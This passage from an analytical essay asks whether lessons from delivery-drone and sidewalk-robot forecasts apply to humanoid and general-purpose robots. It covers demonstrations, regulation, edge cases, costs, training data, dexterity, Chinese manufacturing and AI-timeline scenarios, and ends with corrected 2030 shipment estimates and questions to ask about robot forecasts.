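maximise Σ log *p*(movement at time *t* | image at time *t*, instruction)

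Du and Isayama cite Google's RT-2, from July 2023, as an early example. It combined models trained on text and images with a database of robot movements that Google had spent a year and a half collecting. In Google's tests, RT-2 succeeded in 62 percent of attempts in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for the previous model. Knowledge from the internet helped it handle objects and instructions missing from the robot data, but a 38 percent failure rate was far too high for a factory.

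When robots learn by imitation, small errors build up. If the hand drifts a centimetre from the recorded path, the next image looks a little different from anything in the recordings, so the model is more likely to make another mistake. Developers therefore also let robots practise and learn from the results. The US company Physical Intelligence reported in November 2025 that this more than doubled its robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. Counterpoint describes a newer approach that adds a world model, which predicts how the scene will change as the robot acts.

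Optimists argue that a robot trained this way can learn a new task from more data instead of new code, and that the same model can improve at many tasks at once. But companies have to produce most of the data themselves. Tesla's cars record their surroundings while customers drive them, but Tesla has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 just to practise tasks. If 10,000 of them practised for ten hours a day, they would record 100,000 hours daily. Many buyers also use humanoids to produce training data for better ones, which accounts for some of the growth in shipments.

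Unitree's chairman, Wang Xingxing, expects the technical turning point in 2027 or 2028. Potential customers in China have become more cautious. In Morgan Stanley's survey, 64 percent said they might adopt humanoids within three years, slightly more than in 2025, but on average they had pushed back their expected adoption dates by about a year. Only 18 percent were satisfied with what the robots can do now, down from 23 percent. *China's humanoid robot investment set to accelerate* (webindia123, 2026) reports that the bank expects the first commercial deployments in selected tasks in 2027 but does not expect widespread adoption soon.

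## Which delivery lessons apply to general-purpose robots

Delivery forecasters read too much into demonstrations, treated regulation as a short fixed delay, underestimated edge cases, and calculated costs assuming ideal conditions. Each error depends on circumstances that may differ between a drone over a suburb and a robot in a factory.

| Error | When it misleads forecasters | Factories and warehouses | Homes |
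|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Outsiders cannot see the failure rate or the human help | Partly, because buyers can run trials | Yes |
| Regulation | An authority wants evidence that the machine cannot yet supply | Little, until robots work among people | Less than for drones |
| Edge cases | Situations vary and failures are costly | Few, if the task is narrow | More than on a pavement |
| Costs | The machine is idle, slow or in need of help | Often slow, seldom idle | Mostly idle |

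### What a demonstration proves

Humanoid videos leave out as much as Amazon's drone video did. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, writes that a person with a remote control, or else a fixed program, is usually behind the backflips and dances. Fewer than 10 percent of the humanoids made last year went into real-world applications, according to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*.

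A demonstration is weaker evidence for a general-purpose robot than it was for a delivery drone. Amazon's 2013 video showed a drone delivering a parcel, which was the whole of the promised job. A video of a humanoid folding a shirt is evidence only about folding shirts, but the forecasts cover thousands of other jobs. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes today's most advanced systems as able to do complex tasks they have seen before but highly likely to fail outside their training data. It also reports that π0.7, a model from Physical Intelligence, nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which nobody had trained it to do. That is progress towards a general-purpose robot, but a household would need one that completes such tasks.

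A company can protect itself by testing a robot on its own site. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), GXO began piloting Agility's Digit in late 2023, so it had about half a year to see how often the robot failed before signing a contract.

For household robots, the only evidence is videos. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks complains that the "homes" in them are film sets with wide walkways, no clutter and no people. He has some authority here, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes. He also recalls a 2019 video in which a US carmaker and a humanoid company showed a robot getting out of a van and carrying a parcel up three steps to a front door. Seven years later, he thinks robots are not much closer to doing this in practice.

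### Regulation on private property

The FAA controls shared airspace, and it wanted evidence about detecting other aircraft that drone companies could not yet provide. A factory owner needs no similar permission to install a robot, and can keep people away from it. Companies typically fence off older industrial robots because they are so large and fast (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Adding ten years of regulatory delay to a forecast for factory robots would therefore be a mistake.

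But a fence also removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid. Black argues that demand will not take off unless the robots can do several jobs alongside workers. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions of Digit will be able to work beside people, according to O'Brien. Without a fence, Agility would face a smaller version of the drone companies' problem, because it must convince employers that the robot is safe and needs many hours of operation among people to prove it.

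Stopping is also harder for a robot on two legs. A sidewalk robot can stand still when it cannot determine what to do, but a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on somebody. Black reports that the next Digit will put down its load and squat when it meets a safety situation it cannot interpret. *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots* (Edwards, 2025) quotes Brooks's advice to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot until somebody builds a safer kind, which would be difficult in most kitchens.

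1X did not have to wait for a rule like the FAA's Part 108 before it opened orders for its household robot. Rules for home robots may come later, after accidents or break-ins. Longreads (2025) mentions the fear that hackers could gain physical access to a house through its robot. It also quotes Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who was not sure the company believed in home humanoids "in the foreseeable future".

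Trade rules could matter more than safety rules for US forecasts. Chinese companies ship nearly all the world's humanoids, and Black reports that the Federal Communications Commission has added Chinese robots to its import ban list. A forecast of US adoption that assumes Chinese prices may be far too high even if the robots work.

### Edge cases at work and at home

Whether rare failures ruin a business depends on how much each one costs and who is there to fix it. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) describes parcel-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded. The machines run by themselves but drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. They have sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 years of combined robot time, or about 500 an hour. If "a few" means three, they fail about once in 170 packages. That rate is good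 enough for a sorting centre, where most packages survive a fall and a worker is nearby.

The same success rate, about 99.4 percent, would be poor in a home. Suppose a robot has to move 60 objects to clear up after dinner. The chance that it drops at least one is:

1 − 0.994⁶⁰ ≈ 30 percent

A sidewalk robot tries not to touch anything, whereas a household robot has to handle much of what it meets. Its success rate would probably be lower than that of a robot handling parcels, since plates, toys and wet cloths vary more than parcels do. When it drops a glass, the customer has to sweep up the pieces.

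Homes are easier than streets in one respect: there is no fast traffic, so a robot that is unsure what to do can usually wait for a remote worker. If customers accept a stranger looking through the robot's cameras, remote help could make household robots usable well before they are autonomous, as it did for sidewalk robots.

Driverless vans succeeded in China because companies narrowed the task, and factories and warehouses let robot companies do the same. At GXO's site, Digit lifts plastic containers off mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. But a general-purpose robot doing one narrow job has to compete with machines built only for that job.

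### Costs per hour of useful work

Delivery cost forecasts assumed that machines would be busy and need little help. Keeping robots busy is easier in a warehouse, which may run two or three shifts. Robots there also do not have to wait for a customer to come to the kerb.

Black reports that customers have agreed to three-year deals that pay Agility about $100,000 a year for each of 1,000 Digit robots. At $30 an hour, that would buy about 3,333 hours of human work a year. A robot as productive as a person would have to work just over nine hours a day, every day, to do as much. At half a person's output, it would need more than 18 hours a day, which is possible only at a site that runs around the clock.

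Black also sees a mismatch between the yearly fee and the $125,000 cost of the previous Digit's parts. But a three-year contract brings in $300,000, which could cover the parts and leave something for repairs and support. A bigger worry is that Agility had only $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, and that the orders are conditional, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). Like the revenue that Serve failed to earn, conditional orders depend on the customer as well as the maker.

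Idle time is a bigger problem for robots in homes. If 1X's $20,000 robot lasts five years, each hour of chores costs about $11 if it works one hour a day, and less than $3 if it works four. When an employee has to steer it, a $30 hourly wage raises the $11 to $41. The robot vacuum is a discouraging precedent. It is far cheaper and does its one job without help, but after 24 years on the market only 15 percent of US households own one, according to Prof G Media.

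### Can data solve the edge cases?

The main argument against using delivery as a reference class is that robots now learn, and practice at one task can improve a shared model's performance on many others. A larger fleet would then gather more data, handle more edge cases and take on more work. If that happens, forecasts extrapolated from Starship and Amazon will be much too pessimistic.

Goldberg accepts that this will eventually work and asks how long it will take. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of data. Developers cannot download the rest, because robot data must pair video with the commands that moved the motors.

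He considers two shortcuts, simulation and online video. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects, where friction and tiny deformations matter. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from it.

At the 2025 rate of collection, closing the data gap would take 100,000 years. Larger fleets would close it much sooner. The 10,000 practice robots that Tesla plans, each running ten hours a day, would produce about 4,200 years of data annually and would take 24 years to collect 100,000 years of data. If the fleet doubled every year, it would reach that total in the fifth year. So the need for more data looks likely to cause a delay of years or decades, depending mostly on how fast companies build robots.

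Varied training data are harder to get. Ambi's 22 years of data come from sorting parcels, which teaches a robot little about doing laundry. Goldberg therefore recommends starting with narrow paid jobs, combining conventional engineering with learning, and moving on to similar jobs as the data build up. Waymo and Ambi have both done this. China's van makers also moved this way from fixed routes to driving without a prepared map, so Goldberg's approach implies that general-purpose robots would spread gradually, much as the vans did.

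Other researchers doubt that more data of the same kind will be enough. *Media Monitor* reports that Hurst, whose own company sells humanoids, calls the premise fundamentally flawed, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks methods that succeeded for language do not work for robotics.

### Touch and dexterity

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Computers learned from huge datasets to recognise speech, label images and write text, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. Speech software divides sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed. Image software preserves which pixels are next to each other, and language models split text into tokens. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

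Human hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites research finding about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. When Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla were relying on videos of human hands, which don't record the forces she could no longer feel. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

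Binder (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that the hardware has been good enough for decades but robots lacked a controller that could see and think. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. AI can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

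The match experiment partly supports both. The woman did light the match, and a robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for 24 hours would do six hours of human work a day. If it cost $30,000, many factories would want it. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand, and she knew how to recover when she fumbled. Today's robots often can't recover from such mistakes. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* likewise attributes the scarcity of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than to hardware.

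The dispute is therefore largely about how soon AI will acquire that intuition. Brooks was too pessimistic about robotaxis, and he sells a rival kind of robot. A profitable fleet of dexterous humanoids before September 2035 would prove his forecast wrong. Digit would not count yet, because its hands are more like claws and its maker is losing money.

### One machine for many jobs

A general-purpose robot can also spread its development cost over many industries. Amazon had spent more than $2 billion on drones by 2022. If a company spent that much on a robot and sold only 3,000, roughly the size of Starship's fleet, development would cost about $670,000 per robot, compared with $2,000 if it sold a million. Delivery machines had one kind of customer and never reached such volumes outside China.

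Despite this advantage, some costs return with every new job. In *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the spread of robots, adapting them to real workplaces takes as long as solving the AI problem. Baidu had the same difficulty with adaptation when it used a single driving system for many kinds of vehicle. A better model might need much less tuning for each job, which is where π0.7 and its successors could reduce costs the most.

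A general-purpose robot needs parts that any single job leaves idle, such as legs when the job is sorting. Amazon has a million warehouse robots, and nearly every one is built for a single kind of task, presumably because that was cheaper. Humanoids make the most sense where there are many small jobs, none of which would keep a specialized machine busy.

### Faster engineering and Chinese factories

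Amazon's engineers worked on drones for most of a decade without much help from AI. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have now largely stopped writing their own code. Robot makers can use the same AI tools to design parts, write control software and analyse failures, so they may solve problems in months that took Amazon years.

Delivery companies spent much of their time on work that is harder to speed up with software, such as test flights, crash investigations and opening sites. By the rule of thumb used for Amazon's drones, a maker needs about 300,000 accident-free hours to show that its robots have fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. Running around the clock, 100 robots would take four months to reach that total, while 10,000 would take 30 hours. A major software update may mean starting again. AI could therefore help most once a company has a large fleet,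 but a fault shared by every robot would also do the most damage then.

The delivery comparison is weakest for hardware. Humanoids use many of the cheap car parts that helped China's van makers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, finds that Chinese makers of four-legged robots have cut prices to more than 90 percent below Boston Dynamics' prices. Output of four-legged robots reached about 81,000 in 2025. The scarcest humanoid parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that convert a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Current world output of these parts would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, ten times as many as makers are shipping.

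It is less clear how much cheaper humanoids can become. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines carrying real loads might, at best, shrink to a quarter of their size and price. *Android Dreams* projects that costs will fall by 20 percent with each doubling of production. At that rate, costs would fall to a quarter after about six doublings, or at some 70 times today's volume, so the two forecasts would be compatible for several years.

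Cheap hardware and plentiful investment make high shipment forecasts believable without making the robots useful. Nuro had a manufacturing agreement with BYD and still gave up its delivery vehicle. Agility designed its Oregon plant to produce 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it produces between 150 and 500.

### How AI-timeline writers get to robots

Some writers on AI timelines expect robots to spread far faster than any delivery machine has. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates the obstacles to AI progress that sceptics raise, such as limited computing power, from the obstacles to automation, such as the time it takes to build factories and change regulations. Delivery forecasts are evidence mainly about the obstacles to automation.

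In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI far surpasses humans by late 2027. In one of its two endings, the US and China set up special economic zones where governments waive red tape and AI directs the conversion of factories. By the end of 2028, about a year after superintelligence, the zones produce a million new robots a month. The scenario bases this pace on the conversion of car factories during the Second World War and on the fact that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

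A million robots a month is 240 times the rate at which makers will ship humanoids in 2026, although the scenario counts robots of every kind. The AI Futures Project has since moved its date for superintelligence, which in *AI 2040* would arrive in 2030 if governments did not act. If the interval between superintelligence and a million robots a month stayed the same, robot production would reach that level in about 2031.

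Binder uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast production could grow if machines did all the work, including making more machines. He finds that it could double about every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double, while robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Forethought, a research organisation that *AI 2027* also cites on the "industrial explosion", summarises his result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

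Denain and Rivière are more cautious because they assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. In their scenario, robots become able to do most manual work and demand surges at the end of 2027. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

| Source | Starting point | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence, late 2027 | About a year | A million robots of all kinds a month |
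| Denain and Rivière | Robots can do most manual work, end of 2027 | Three years | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, perhaps 5 to 10 million |
| Binder | AI can do human cognitive work, no fixed date | A few years | Tens of millions of robots |

All three forecasts start from a machine that already has a capable controller, so they assume that most edge cases are solved and most remote workers are unnecessary. The record of delivery automation is relevant to when such a machine will arrive and to the delays afterwards, but it cannot refute forecasts that take the machine as given.

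Binder argues that those delays hardly matter. If one state bans the robots, factories will open in the next, and a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or 2050. China's delivery vans support this argument, since companies expanded in the cities that let them in. Ireland's drones count against it, because early permission led to only a small service. Binder could fairly reply that drone delivery was never profitable enough to cause a boom, but then his argument depends on robots being very profitable.

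He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would replace a $30-an-hour worker and pay for itself in six weeks. At half a worker's output, it would take 12 weeks. If that slower robot cost $125,000, the parts bill for the older Digit, it would take just under a year, excluding support costs. If companies could buy such a robot today, they would order every one that makers could build. But most humanoids go to performances, research and data collection, so the robots on sale must fall well short of the one in his calculation.

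### Correcting a forecast with the delivery record

Goldman Sachs forecast in August 2026 that makers would ship 890,000 humanoids in 2030. The starting point of 50,000 assumed earlier is fairly solid. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 16,500 for the third quarter, bringing that firm's nine-month count to 35,600. A similar fourth quarter would bring the year's total to about 52,000.

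One way to correct the forecast is to multiply it by the realised shares of the delivery forecasts. Another is to assume that shipments reach 890,000 late, by the 18 months to five years that delivery launches typically slipped. With steady growth from 50,000 in 2026, shipments in 2030 would then be:

50,000 × (890,000 ÷ 50,000)^(4 ÷ (4 + delay in years))

| Correction | Humanoids shipped in 2030 |
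|---|---|
| Lowest realised share (0.05%) | About 450 |
| Lower quartile (2.5%) | 22,000 |
| Median (50%) | 445,000 |
| Upper quartile (100%) | 890,000 |
| Highest (113%) | 1 million |
| 18 months late | 410,000 |
| Five years late | 180,000 |

The two lowest results would require shipments to fall below this year's level. That could happen if dancing robots went out of fashion, but the shares behind those results are a poor guide here because they come from forecasts that started near zero or from a service that had barely begun. The other results span a more than fivefold range, from 180,000 to a million.

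Even this range is only a rough guide. It is based on 11 realised shares, some of them from one-year company targets, and on delays in launches rather than in reaching forecast volumes. Its upper end is also too low, because the 11 exclude forecasts that proved far too cautious, such as the FAA's 2014 estimate of 7,500 drones.

Other reference classes lead to very different forecasts. According to Denain and Rivière, production of four-legged robots doubled every ten months between 2022 and 2025, while production of robotic arms is doubling about every eight years. Humanoid shipments would grow from 50,000 in 2026 to 1.4 million in 2030 at the rate for four-legged robots, or to 70,000 at the rate for robotic arms.

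The correction also applies only to the number of robots shipped, which can differ from the number at work. If manufacturing and logistics keep their 18 percent share of shipments, the median result includes about 80,000 robots for those industries. If AI solves the control problem before 2030, the delivery record will be the wrong reference class and all these numbers could be far too low.

### Questions to ask about a robot forecast

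- Does the number count robots built, robots in use or work done? Serve met its target of 2,000 robots, but fewer than 800 were active each day.
- Did somebody count the starting figure? Gartner began with 20,000 delivery drones in 2020, probably many times the real number.
- How often do people help the robot, and how many robots does each of them oversee? Starship's "99 percent" autonomy left out both.
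- Who else has to agree? McKinsey's driverless vans needed customers to come out to the street.
- What is the cheapest alternative? McKinsey's driverless vans had to compete with parcel lockers as well as with drivers.
- Will anybody outside the company demand proof of safety, and can the robot already supply it? In the early years, US drone companies could not.
- Has the maker narrowed the task, and is there enough of that work to pay for the robot? Chinese vans had millions of parcels to carry between depots and stations.
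- What result would prove the forecast wrong? Musk's promise of Optimus "at scale" in late 2027 came without a number.
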